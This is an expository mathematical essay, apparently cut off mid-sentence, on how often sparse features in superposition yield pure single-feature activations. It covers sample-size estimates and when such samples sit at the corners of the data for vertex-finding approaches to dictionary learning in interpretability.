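# Pure single-feature samples from sparse features, and their use in vertex finding

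## Sparse features and the samples that contain only one of them

A neural network processes an input in a series of layers. Each layer outputs a vector h of d numbers, called the layer's activation for that input. Interpretability research tries to work out what a trained network computes, and much of it assumes that an activation is a sum of contributions from separate features. A feature is a property of the input that may be present or absent, such as "this text is in French". Feature i has a fixed vector w_i, called its feature direction, and adds that vector to the activation in proportion to how strongly the feature is present.

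The assumption is hard to satisfy because a layer may have only thousands of dimensions, while the network seems to represent millions of distinct concepts (*Math for AI safety*, 2026). A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores n features, with n larger than d, must let some of their directions overlap. This is called superposition. Projecting the activation onto one feature's direction, the obvious way to read off that feature's strength, then also picks up a share of any active feature whose direction overlaps with it. This unwanted share is called interference. It does limited harm when features are rare, because few of them are active at once.

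If features are rare enough, many inputs contain exactly one of them, and the activation for such an input points exactly along that feature's direction. Someone who does not know the directions might then find them among the recorded activations.

### The toy model of 2022

Nobody knows the true features of a large trained network in advance, so in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) defined their own and generated synthetic inputs x with n entries, one per feature. Each entry x_i is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The feature probability p = 1 − S is the chance that a given feature is active, and the mean active count λ = np is the average number of features active at once. Elhage and colleagues remark in a footnote that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice and that an exponential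 or power-law distribution would also be natural.

The network itself has two steps. It first compresses the n feature strengths into d numbers,

h = Wx,

where W is a matrix with d rows and n columns, and column i is the feature direction w_i. It then tries to recover the strengths from h:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Multiplying by Wᵀ projects h onto each feature direction. The vector b adds one offset per feature, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x′ and x, weighting each feature by its importance.

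Without ReLU, the model does best at any sparsity S by giving the d most important features perpendicular directions and dropping the rest. With ReLU, the best solution depends on S. Elhage and colleagues show this with five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the ReLU model also keeps only two. At 80% sparsity, where an average of one feature is active per sample, it keeps the four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, where the average is one half, it stores all five in directions that form a pentagon.

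Later work has made the 2022 picture more formal. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) defines superposition by two conditions. Every feature's direction must have a non-zero inner product with that of some other feature in the set, and a single decoder must recover every feature's strength to within a stated tolerance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) adopts this definition and separates two easily confused problems, recovering the strengths when the directions are known and identifying the directions when they are not.

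### One active feature

Written out, the compression step is h = x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 + … + x_n w_n. If feature i is the only active one, every term but one vanishes and

h = x_i w_i.

Such an activation is a pure sample. Since x_i is positive, it lies on the ray of feature i, the half-line from the origin along w_i. Inputs that contain only this feature at different strengths give different points on the same ray, and in the toy model these points fill the segment from the origin to w_i. A single pure sample is therefore enough to determine the feature's direction, provided one can tell that it is pure.

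If all five directions in the pentagon have length 1, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and have inner product 0.31, while the others are 144° apart and have inner product −0.81. When only feature 1 is active, at full strength, the five projections are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the two negative projections, and an offset of −0.31 removes the two small positive ones. The same offset also lowers the correct value for feature 1, so reducing one error increases the other.

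When features 1 and 2 fire together at full strength, the projection onto w_1 is 1.31 instead of 1. *Math for AI safety* uses this example to illustrate interference. For finding directions, this error matters less than the position of the activation, w_1 + w_2, which lies halfway between the two features' rays. Features 1 and 3, which lie on either side of feature 2, cause a worse problem. When they fire at equal strength, their sum falls exactly on the ray of feature 2, at 0.62 times that strength, and nobody could tell this mixture from a weak pure sample of feature 2 by looking at the activation alone. Exactly equal strengths would be a coincidence, but nearly equal strengths also put the sum close to that ray.

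### What sparsity does to training and to the data

The same sparsity that makes superposition worthwhile in this model also produces the pure samples. The link shows up in the loss, the error that training reduces. Elhage and colleagues split the expected loss by the number of active features:

L = (1 − S)ⁿ L_n + … + (1 − S) Sⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + Sⁿ L_0,

where L_k is the loss on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, the last two terms dominate. L_0 concerns empty inputs and only penalises positive offsets. That leaves L_1, the loss on inputs with one active feature. For equally important features at full strength it is

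L_1 = Σ_i (1 − ReLU(‖w_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j)².

The first sum falls when the model represents a feature well. The second is interference, and a pair of features contributes nothing to it as long as w_j·w_i + b_j is zero or negative. Directions can therefore overlap without adding to the loss on these inputs if they point away from each other, or if the offset is negative enough to cancel a small positive overlap. In the linear model, every overlap adds to the loss, whatever its sign. The inputs that allow superposition with little added loss are also the ones whose activations lie on a single ray.

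Shi and colleagues analyze the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the two are stored in opposite directions, so h = x_1 − x_2. A ReLU decoder recovers both features exactly when at most one is active. It fails when both are active, because their contributions cancel and h is zero. If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, this happens with probability p², and the total expected error is 2p². Storing one feature exactly and always reporting the other as absent has an expected error of p. Sharing the dimension therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.1, the expected error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without it.

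*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies the extreme case, where each input has exactly one active feature, picked at random, with a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every activation is then a pure sample. Superposition still appears, and the arrangements in two dimensions include regular polygons.

Superposition does not show that pure samples are plentiful. It can help when each feature is rare, meaning that p is small, but a pure sample also requires the other n − 1 features to be inactive at the same time, which depends on the mean active count λ. With five features at 90% sparsity, about a third of all inputs contain exactly one feature. With 400 features, a number Elhage and colleagues also used, an average of 40 are active at the same sparsity, so pure samples almost never occur.

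Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, give a clear example of superposition where pure samples almost never occur. They trained the toy model with n = 10,000 equally important features and a mean active count of λ = 50. At every width they tried, the model represented more features than it had dimensions. Because the features fire independently, an input with exactly one active feature turns up about once in 10²⁰ draws. In their theory, the model starts to represent every feature at a width of roughly λ log(n/λ), up to a constant factor. A wide enough layer can meet this condition even when λ is far above 1, so evidence that a network uses superposition is weak evidence about whether its activations contain pure samples.

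### Directions times strengths

The problem of finding the directions has a compact form. Record the activations for N inputs and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix H, with d rows. Place the feature strengths for the same inputs side by side in a matrix X, with n rows and no negative entries. Then

H = WX,

or in words: activations = directions × feature strengths. In a trained network the equation holds at best approximately, with a remainder for noise and for whatever the features fail to describe. A pure sample is a column of H whose partner in X has a single non-zero entry.

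In the toy model, we can read W from the trained weights and compare it with an estimate, which makes the model a convenient test bed. With a real network, we can run inputs and record H, but we don't know W or X. Recovering both from H is called dictionary learning. Compressed sensing, the classical theory of recovering a sparse vector from few measurements, does not cover this problem because it assumes that W is known.

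Many pairs of W and X give the same H. Some differences between them are harmless, since doubling w_i and halving its strengths, or reordering the features, leaves the rays unchanged. But the directions themselves can also be wrong. For example, non-negative combinations of any three directions in the plane at 120° to one another reach every point of the plane. Three such directions therefore reproduce the pentagon data perfectly, even though they are two features too few and may not include any of the true directions. A perfect fit to the activations thus doesn't prove that the directions are right, and narrowing the choice requires a further assumption.

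### Separability and vertex finding

One such assumption is separability, which requires every hidden component to appear unmixed somewhere in the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) states it for features in networks: each feature is active alone in at least one datapoint. In H = WX, this means that for every i, some column of H is a positive multiple of w_i. The recorded activations then contain every w_i up to length, and the task is to pick out the right columns.

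One way to pick out unmixed samples is by their position. Suppose each sample is a weighted average of three components, with non-negative weights that sum to one. All samples then lie in a triangle whose corners are the components. Only unmixed samples can sit at the corners, while mixtures fall on the edges or in the interior. Vertex finding recovers the hidden components by locating the corners of the data cloud. Jiang and Ke (2025), in *Semi-supervised Vertex Hunting, with Applications in Network and Text Analysis*, call it vertex hunting and point out that it can fail when no sample sits at a corner of the true triangle. Several triangles then enclose the same cloud, and an algorithm that relies on unmixed samples may not return the true one.

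Feature strengths do not sum to one, so the natural shape for activations is a cone, the set of all sums of data points with non-negative weights. The cone's corners are its extreme rays. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization through Cone Collapse* (2025) defines a ray as extreme if any two points of the cone that sum to a point on the ray must both lie on that ray. For data without negative entries, dividing each column by its sum turns the cone into a convex hull and the extreme rays into ordinary vertices, as *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) explains. But activations often have negative entries, and the pentagon's cone is the whole plane, which has no extreme rays. Separability therefore guarantees that pure samples exist, but not that they lie on extreme rays.

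Splitting a non-negative matrix into two non-negative factors is hard in general and usually has many solutions. Under separability, the task reduces to finding the vertices of a convex hull. An algorithm can do this in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the data. *Fast and Robust Recursive Algorithms for Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2012) makes this point for satellite and aerial images, where the unmixed samples are pixels that show a single material. Text analysis uses a version of the separability assumption, in which some words occur in only one topic.

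A related idea in signal processing comes closer to superposition because it allowed more hidden sources than measurements. *A Unified Approach to Sparse Signal Processing* (2009), a review, describes methods for separating mixed signals when at most one source is significantly active at any instant. One can then work out each source's mixing direction individually. The review describes the restriction to one active source at a time as a major limitation of one such method.

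The same restriction is the difficulty for neural networks, where we need to know how sparse features must be for the activations to contain enough pure samples to reveal the directions, and how the estimates change as features begin to fire together. Features sometimes fire together by chance, and if they are independent, λ determines how often. They also fire together because the things they represent are related. Prieto and colleagues stress that realistic features are neither sparse nor uncorrelated in the way the toy model assumes. In text, for example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together. A feature that fires only when another does has no pure samples, even if both are rare.

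## Estimating how many pure samples a dataset holds

Suppose that n features fire independently of one another, each with probability p. Feature i is the only active one if it fires, which has probability p, and the other n − 1 do not, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n features could be the active one, so

P(exactly one active) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

Some inputs contain no feature at all. In the toy model their activations are exactly zero and easy to discard, so the number to watch is the share of pure samples among the rest. Dividing by the probability that at least one feature is active gives

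pure share = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With five features, as in the pentagon, the pure share is 98% at p = 0.01, 90% at p = 0.05, 80% at p = 0.1, 43% at p = 0.3 and 16% at p = 0.5. Pure samples are common here even when each feature is present in 30% of the inputs.

That is mostly because five is a small number. When n is large and p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−λ), and the number of active features roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The formula then simplifies to

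pure share ≈ λ / (e^λ − 1),

where p matters only through λ = np. The share is 58% at λ = 1, 3.4% at λ = 5 and about 4 in 100 million at λ = 20. A feature probability of 1% is therefore compatible with almost any answer. It gives a pure share of 98% with 5 features, 58% with 100, about 3% with 500 and next to nothing with 2,000.

For small λ the pure share is close to 1 − λ/2, so a share of 95% requires λ to be about 0.1. This estimate helps in interpreting theorems that assume extreme sparsity, such as one about sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few directions at a time. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that the best such network recovers the true features as S approaches 1, provided no two feature directions have a positive inner product. Their intuition is that almost every input then has a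 single active feature, but how close S must be to 1 for this to hold depends on n. Their experiments use 200 features, and at S = 0.99 an average of two are active, so only 31% of the non-zero inputs are pure. A 95% pure share would require S to be about 0.9995.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of approximating the training loss of sparse autoencoders and related methods by the loss on single-feature inputs alone. For p ≤ 1/n, the error is at most n²Cp², where C is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. Since np = λ, the bound is Cλ². At λ = 0.1 it is 1% of C. At λ = 1, the largest value the theorem permits, the bound is C, which the error could never exceed anyway, so the theorem is informative only when λ is well below 1.

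### Pure samples in synthetic benchmarks

Synthetic datasets for testing feature-finding methods vary widely in λ. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses λ = 1 by default, so more than half of its non-zero samples are pure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, each active with probability 0.00625. Although each feature is rarely active, λ is 20, and only one sample in about 26 million is pure. The synthetic tests in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) have an average of 60 active features per sample. If the features are independent and equally frequent, the chance that a sample is pure is below one in 10²⁴.

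*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) aims for more realism, with 16,384 features and an average of 34 active at once. If the features fired independently, about 6 samples in 100 trillion would be pure. But 10,752 of them can fire only when a parent feature does, so those features have no pure samples.

The average can also mislead when the number of active features doesn't vary as it would if features fired independently. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes synthetic data with 100 features, exactly 5 of which are active in every sample, so no sample is pure. If each feature instead fired independently with probability 0.05, the average would still be 5, but about 3% of samples would be pure.

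The directions can still be recovered from data that lacks pure samples. One of the four types of sparse autoencoder that Korznikov and colleagues tested on their equal-frequency data found 99.9% of the true directions, while the other three found almost none. The lack of pure samples does rule out methods that need each feature to appear alone in at least one sample.

### How many samples it takes to see every feature alone

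Such a method needs at least one pure sample of every feature. A given feature appears alone on a given input with probability

q = p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

It fails to do so on all N inputs with probability (1 − q)ᴺ, which is close to e^(−qN). The probability that at least one of the n features is missing is at most the sum of these, n e^(−qN). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for N gives

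N ≈ ln(n/δ) / (p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹).

This is a version of the coupon collector's problem, the problem of working out how many packets one must buy to own every card in a set. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) uses the ordinary version to set a lower limit on the number of samples needed for dictionary learning. Each direction must contribute to at least one sample, since otherwise the data don't depend on it. Meeting this requirement takes on the order of (1/p) ln n samples. Requiring each feature to appear alone in at least one sample multiplies that number by 1/(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, or roughly e^λ. The table compares the two requirements for 100 features and δ = 0.05.

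| p | λ | Pure share | N for every feature to appear | N for every feature to appear alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 95% | 7,600 | 8,400 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 58% | 760 | 2,060 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 3.1% | 150 | 24,400 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.03% | 76 | 2.6 million |

As features become more frequent, the number of samples needed to see a given feature at all always falls. The number needed to see it alone falls at first, then becomes very large. For the equal-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues, the same formula gives about 900 billion samples.

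Relying on pure samples multiplies the number of samples needed by e^λ, and other approaches may avoid this factor. Spielman and colleagues prove that when there are as many dimensions as features and no noise, a number of samples proportional to n ln n is enough to determine the directions, even if each feature is active in a fixed fraction of the samples. Their proof does not cover superposition, but it does cover datasets with almost no pure samples, such as one with 1,000 features and p = 0.05, where about 50 features are active at once.

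One pure sample per feature may be too few in practice, because a lone point on a ray looks much like any mixture. Making sure that all 100 features appear alone at least five times takes about 4,250 samples, roughly twice the N = 2,060 in the table's second row. The increase is less than fivefold because at N = 2,060 each feature already appears alone between seven and eight times on average, and that many samples are needed only to cover the features that appear alone far less often than average.

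Noise can increase the number of samples needed. *On the Minimax Risk of Dictionary Learning* (Jung, Eldar and Görtz, 2015) considers noisy samples and directions that overlap only slightly. It shows that, for any method, the total squared error over all n directions can approach zero only if N grows in proportion to n² and in inverse proportion to the signal-to-noise ratio. At λ = 1, N needs to grow only like n ln n to provide a pure sample of every feature. So with many features and noticeable noise, a dataset could contain a pure sample of every feature and still be too small for accurate estimates.

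### The cheapest feature probability

The number of samples is smallest where q is largest. The logarithm of q is ln p + (n − 1) ln(1 − p), and its slope is zero when

1/p = (n − 1)/(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/n, or λ = 1. At that point (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to 1/e, and the requirement becomes N ≈ e · n · ln(n/δ).

If p is below 1/n, most samples that contain a feature are pure, but most inputs contain nothing (90% of them at p = 0.001 in the table). If p is above 1/n, each feature appears often but nearly always with others, and the fraction of its samples that are pure falls exponentially as p rises. The number of inputs needed to see a rare feature grows only in proportion to 1/p, so too much sparsity raises the required N less than too little does. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 0.1 multiplies N by about 4, while going to λ = 10 multiplies it by about 1,250.

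The optimum is based on every input the network processes. If empty activations are not counted, even sparser data is better. Only about 800 of the 8,400 inputs at p = 0.001 are non-zero, compared with about 1,300 of the 2,060 at p = 0.01. A vertex-finding algorithm that starts from those 800 samples has far fewer mixtures to reject.

### Why more data helps so little

Someone studying a trained network can't choose p, but can usually record more activations. To see how far this goes, hold p fixed and let the number of features grow, so that λ grows with it. For all of them to appear alone, the expected number of pure samples per feature, about Np e^(−λ), has to be at least around ln n. Solving for λ gives a ceiling:

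λ ≤ ln(Np / ln n).

Because of the logarithm, ten times as much data raises the ceiling on λ by only 2.3. With p = 0.001, a million samples support a λ of about 4.8, a billion support 11.6 and a trillion support 18.4. Each thousandfold increase in data allows about seven more active features.

The ceiling is useful mainly as a quick test. If dozens of features are active at once, as may be the case in language models, no feasible dataset of independent features will contain a pure sample of each, almost regardless of the exact values of N, p and n. If λ is around 2 or 3, an ordinary dataset is probably enough.

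### Unequal frequencies

Real features differ greatly in how often they occur. If feature j has probability p_j, then λ is the sum of all the probabilities, and feature i appears alone with probability

q_i = p_i × (product of 1 − p_j over all other features j).

The product is nearly the same for every feature as long as none is very common, so q_i is roughly proportional to p_i and the rarest feature determines the sample size. If q_min is the probability that the rarest feature appears alone, the required N lies between ln(1/δ)/q_min and ln(n/δ)/q_min. The lower bound is the number of samples required for the rarest feature by itself, and the upper bound would be enough if all features were that rare.

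In one setting, Liu and colleagues use 1,000 features with λ = 1 and make the probability of the i-th most common feature proportional to 1/i, so the most common is active on 13% of inputs and the rarest on about 0.013%. The pure share is still 58 or 59%, almost the same as with equal frequencies. But seeing every feature alone, with δ = 0.05, takes about 160,000 samples, compared with 27,000 when frequencies are equal. By then the most common feature has appeared alone nearly 9,000 times and the rarest about eight times. Seeing each of the 100 most common features alone takes only about 12,000 samples. A dataset too small to give a complete list of directions can therefore still give a good partial one, missing mostly the rare features.

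Pure samples are much scarcer when features are rare and λ is large. Korznikov and colleagues also generated data in which feature probabilities range from about 3 in a million to 6%, with the average number of active features again near 20. The rarest feature there appears alone about once in a few hundred trillion samples.

Very common features also reduce the number of pure samples for every other feature, because each factor 1 − p_j in the product applies to all the other features. A feature active on 40% of inputs, like the most frequent one in SynthSAEBench before adjustments, removes 40% of the other features' pure samples. A feature active on every input removes all of them, although it only shifts the other activations by a roughly constant vector, which one could try to subtract.

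### Nearly pure samples

So far, a sample with even a weak second feature has not counted as pure. A looser rule accepts a sample if one feature's strength is at least 1/η times the sum of the others' strengths. With η = 0.1, the main feature is at least ten times as strong as the rest combined, and if all feature directions have the same length, the activation lies within 6° of that feature's ray.

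Assume that strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, as in the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, and that k features are active. Pick one of them and call its strength x. The other k − 1 strengths have to add up to at most ηx. The points that satisfy this fill a corner of a (k − 1)-dimensional cube, with volume (ηx)^(k−1)/(k−1)!. Averaging over x multiplies this by η-free factor 1/k, and since any of the k features could be the strong one, a factor of k cancels it. The result is

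P(nearly pure | k active) = η^(k−1) / (k−1)!.

For η = 0.1, this is 10% with two active features, 0.5% with three and about 1 in 6,000 with four. The rule therefore admits some samples with two active features and very few with more.

To get the effect on a whole dataset, one has to weight these probabilities by how often each k occurs. If the number of active features is Poisson with mean λ, the number of usable samples rises by a factor of

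1 + λη/2 + (λη)²/12 + (λη)³/144 + …

Setting η = 0.1 raises the chance of a usable sample by 5% at λ = 1 and 27% at λ = 5. At λ = 20, it multiplies the chance by 2.4, from 4 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million. Even η = 0.5, which accepts samples where the main feature is only twice as strong as the rest, raises it to only about one in a million. With uniform strengths, accepting nearly pure samples therefore adds modestly to the usable samples in a dataset that already has pure ones, but doesn't make up for a lack of them.

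### Heavy-tailed strengths

The uniform distribution is unfavourable for pure samples because it has a maximum, so one feature can't be ten times as strong as nineteen others unless all nineteen are close to zero. Elhage and colleagues suggested exponential and power-law strengths as alternatives, which differ a good deal from each other.

Exponential strengths help only a little. The chance of a nearly pure sample is λ e^(−λ/(1+η)), compared with λ e^(−λ) for a strictly pure one. At λ = 20 and η = 0.1, about one sample in 4 million is nearly pure.

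Power laws behave differently because of what probability theorists call the principle of a single big jump. According to *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015), the principle has no agreed definition, but the common idea is that a sum of heavy-tailed variables is most likely to be large because one of its terms is. *Transport in disordered systems* (2019) describes a stronger effect for fat-tailed variables, where the sum and its largest term grow at the same rate as one adds more terms. A power law shows this stronger effect only if its tail is so heavy that its average is infinite.

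A less extreme tail is enough to change the count. Suppose every strength is at least 1 and exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), which gives a finite average of 3. With two active features, one is at least ten times as strong as the other only 3% of the time, less often than with uniform strengths, because the power law produces no values near zero. With twenty active features, one is at least ten times as strong as the other nineteen together about 0.2% of the time. With uniform strengths, the probability is about 10⁻³⁶. If the 3,200 equally frequent features of Korznikov and colleagues had strengths that followed this power law, roughly 20 million samples would be enough to find each feature in nearly pure form, compared with the 900 billion needed for strictly pure samples.

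Heavy tails would also make pure samples easier to find. When feature strengths follow a power law, the longest activations in a dataset are likely to be nearly pure, because their length usually comes from a single very strong feature. With uniform strengths, the longest activations tend to have many active features whose directions partly agree, so they are the worst candidates.

However, a distribution can be heavy-tailed in the technical sense and still rarely produce a sample that one feature dominates. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) notes that the principle extends to a wider class of distributions, known as subexponential. This class includes the log-normal distribution, which *Beyond SAEs* uses for feature strengths, with a narrow standard deviation of 0.25 on the logarithmic scale. With two active features, the chance that one is at least ten times as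 strong as the other is then below one in 10 billion, against 10% for uniform strengths. The principle doesn't help here because it concerns sums far larger than any that such a dataset would contain. One feature is also very unlikely to dominate in the data with exactly five active features, because each strength there is at least 0.5. The other four add up to at least 2, so the fifth would have to reach at least 20 to be ten times their sum. The strengths follow a half-normal curve shifted by 0.5, which places 20 more than 19 standard units out.

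## Checking whether pure samples are corners of the data

Pure samples help vertex finding only if they sit at the corners of the data cloud. In hyperspectral imaging, which records many wavelengths of light at every pixel of an aerial or satellite image, two constraints on how materials mix put them there. *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* (2012) explains that a material's weight in a pixel is the fraction of the pixel's area it covers, so the weights are never negative and add up to one. If the endmembers, the spectra of the pure materials, are sufficiently different, they are the vertices of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in higher dimensions) that contains all the pixels. *Polyhedral Unmixing* (2026) still starts from the same two constraints.

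Feature strengths don't have to sum to one, so when features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, the activation is twice as far from the origin as the average of the two directions. Features that fire together can therefore push an activation beyond the pure samples, and the corners of the data may be mixtures instead of pure samples.

*The Polytopal Neural Network* (2026) describes a network whose layers are built to output only weighted averages of learned reference points, with weights that sum to one. Ordinary networks lack this constraint, so one has to check whether their pure samples are corners of the data.

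### A test for bounded strengths

If every strength ranges from 0 to 1 and all combinations occur, the possible inputs x fill an n-dimensional cube. The activations fill the image of that cube under W, which is called a zonotope. Each vertex of the zonotope is the image of a corner of the cube, where every feature is either off or at full strength.

A point is a vertex of a convex shape if there is some direction u in which it lies farther out than every other point. How far out an activation lies in direction u is given by

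u·h = x_1 (u·w_1) + x_2 (u·w_2) + … + x_n (u·w_n).

This is largest when every feature with a positive u·w_i is at full strength and every feature with a negative one is off. For the winner to be w_i alone, feature i must be the only one with a positive inner product. So feature i is a vertex only if some direction u satisfies

u·w_i > 0 and u·w_j < 0 for every other feature j.

If such a u exists, w_i is a vertex. Only the signs matter, so the lengths of the directions do not affect the result. This helps because the directions in a trained pentagon are not exactly of length 1, as Elhage and colleagues note.

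In two dimensions, feature i passes the test if the angle between its two neighbours, measured through w_i, is more than 180°. These angles add up to 720° over all features, because the sum counts each gap between neighbours twice. At most three features can therefore pass, however many there are in the plane.

### Triangles, pairs and other arrangements

When all features are equally important and equally rare, the toy model tends to arrange their directions in regular shapes. The table lists the corners of the resulting data clouds, assuming each direction has length 1.

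| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Vertices of the data | Vertices that are pure samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Two perpendicular antipodal pairs | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Hexagon | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Two triangles in perpendicular planes | 6 | 4 | 36 | 0 |

In the triangle, any two directions are 120° apart, and u = w_i passes the test for feature i. But the three directions add up to zero, so the sum of any two is the negative of the third and also has length 1. The data fill a regular hexagon whose corners alternate between features and sums of two features. We can't tell which three corners are the features from the shape or the lengths, but we might be able to tell from the number of samples near each corner, since rare features seldom fire together.

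In the tetrahedron, all the features are also at corners, along with ten mixtures. Four of the mixtures are sums of three features and again have length 1. The other six are sums of two features and have length 1.155, so the corners farthest from the origin are all mixtures.

An antipodal pair consists of two features with opposite directions. Alone, the pair fills a line segment with one feature at each end, and both pass the test. With a second pair at right angles to the first, the data fill a square. Each corner is the sum of one feature from each pair, 45° away from both, and the features themselves lie at the midpoints of the sides. Feature 1 now fails the test because u would need a negative inner product with both members of the other pair, and at most one of these can be negative.

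The same thing happens whenever the features form two or more perpendicular groups and the directions in each group add up to zero. No u can have negative inner products with every direction in a group, so no feature passes. With two triangles, each of the 36 vertices combines a corner of one hexagon with a corner of the other. Elhage and colleagues found that many of their solutions consist of small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, and suggest this may be common in higher dimensions. If so, vertex finding on all the data would fail for much of the toy model, even though the features within a single triangle lie at corners.

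Something similar may happen in transformers, the networks behind most language models and many vision models. A transformer layer contains several attention heads, and each head outputs a weighted average of vectors, with weights that sum to one. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) proposes that activations in the vision model DINOv2 are sums of such averages. A corner of the combined data is then a sum of corners, one from each head. Adding a constant vector to one head's output and subtracting it from another's leaves the total unchanged, so we can't locate each head's corners from the total alone. The paper presents its measurements as compatible with the proposal, not as proof.

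### The pentagon

For a feature in the pentagon, the two neighbours are only 144° apart, so no feature passes the test. The calculation also shows how far inside the data the features lie. Number the features in order around the circle, so that the neighbours of feature 1 are 2 and 5. The sum of two neighbouring directions has length

‖w_1 + w_2‖ = 2 cos 36° = 1.618.

The sum w_1 + w_5 has the same length and lies on the other side of w_1. The midpoint of the line joining these two sums is

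w_1 + (w_2 + w_5)/2 = (1 + cos 72°) w_1 = 1.309 w_1.

The line therefore crosses feature 1's direction at 1.309, beyond the feature's length of 1, so even the strongest pure sample is in the interior.

If at most two features are active at once, the data fill a larger pentagon whose five corners are the sums of neighbouring features. A corner-finding algorithm would return the correct number of directions, five, but each would be 36° from the nearest feature.

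Adding combinations of three features produces five more corners. Feature 1 and its two neighbours sum to

w_5 + w_1 + w_2 = (1 + 2 cos 72°) w_1 = 1.618 w_1,

which points along feature 1 and is as long as the sums of two neighbours. The hull becomes a regular decagon. Half its vertices point between features, and the other half point along features without being pure samples.

A little co-activation is enough for this to matter. Among 10,000 inputs with strengths uniform between 0 and 1 and a feature probability of 0.05, about 2,040 contain exactly one feature and about 107 contain exactly two neighbouring features. A sum x_1 w_1 + x_2 w_2 lies outside the pentagon of pure samples when x_1 + x_2 is greater than 1, which happens half the time. Roughly 54 mixtures therefore lie outside the pentagon, which is enough to put any given feature inside the hull more than nine times out of ten. This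 happens even though about 90% of the non-zero samples are pure, because a hull depends only on its most extreme points. More data makes the problem worse by adding stronger mixtures.

Mixtures can also give the right answer by accident, as they do when the features form a hexagon. Two-dimensional toy models usually represent no more than five features. *Feature Geometry in Toy Models* attributes this to the balance between the loss from ignoring features and the loss from interference, which is best at five. Some combinations of random starting weights and training method still produce a hexagon. Adding a feature direction w_i to its two neighbours then gives 2w_i, and these six sums are the only corners. Each sum points along a true feature direction, even though it contains three active features.

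### Random directions

Feature directions in a large network are unlikely to form perfect polygons, so it helps to know what happens with random directions. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) gives an exact formula for the expected share of a cube's corners that remain vertices after a random projection. For n features in d dimensions, this share equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. The formula gives 6 of 8 corners for the triangle, 14 of 16 for the tetrahedron and 10 of 32 for the pentagon, as in the table. It does not apply to the two antipodal pairs because it requires every set of d directions to be linearly independent.

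If random directions w and −w are equally likely, all corners of the cube have the same chance of surviving, including those with a single active feature. The formula then also gives the probability that a particular feature's pure sample is a vertex. In 100 dimensions, this probability is almost 1 with 150 features, one half with 200 and less than one in a thousand with 250. If all combinations of features occur, a layer with more than about twice as many random feature directions as dimensions therefore has almost no pure samples at the corners of its data.

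### The pure samples on their own

All these problems come from the mixtures. If they were removed first, only points on the features' rays would remain, and the corners of that smaller cloud would be the features. This holds for any number of directions of equal length, because a point on a sphere is never a weighted average of other points on it. The pentagon's pure samples have the five features as their vertices, and a hundred features on a circle would give a hundred vertices.

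A pure sample can be a corner even if its feature is below full strength. In the pentagon, the line between features 2 and 5 crosses feature 1's direction at 0.309, so a pure sample of feature 1 is a corner as long as its strength is greater than 0.309. If a feature's strongest pure sample is weaker than this, it can lie inside the hull of the other features' samples. Dividing each sample by its length prevents this, because it moves every pure sample of a feature to the same point on the unit sphere.

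One must recognise the mixtures before removing them. This is difficult because a lone mixture divided by its length also lands on the unit sphere, where it is as much a corner as the features are. One can tell them apart by the density of the data instead of its corners, because pure samples of the same feature pile up at one point, whereas mixtures with varying strengths spread out.

### When the cone has corners

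A hull depends on how strong each feature can become, and if strengths are unbounded, it keeps growing as the dataset grows. The cone of the data avoids this because it contains every positive multiple of each sample. In *Fast Conical Hull Algorithms for Near-separable Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, Kumar, Sindhwani and Kambadur (2012) call a cone pointed if it does not contain both a non-zero vector and its negative. A pointed cone built from finitely many vectors has a finite, unique set of extreme rays, and every vector in the cone is a non-negative sum of vectors along these rays.

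With a pointed cone, one can also restore the missing sum-to-one rule. Choose a vector p that has a positive inner product with every sample and replace each sample by

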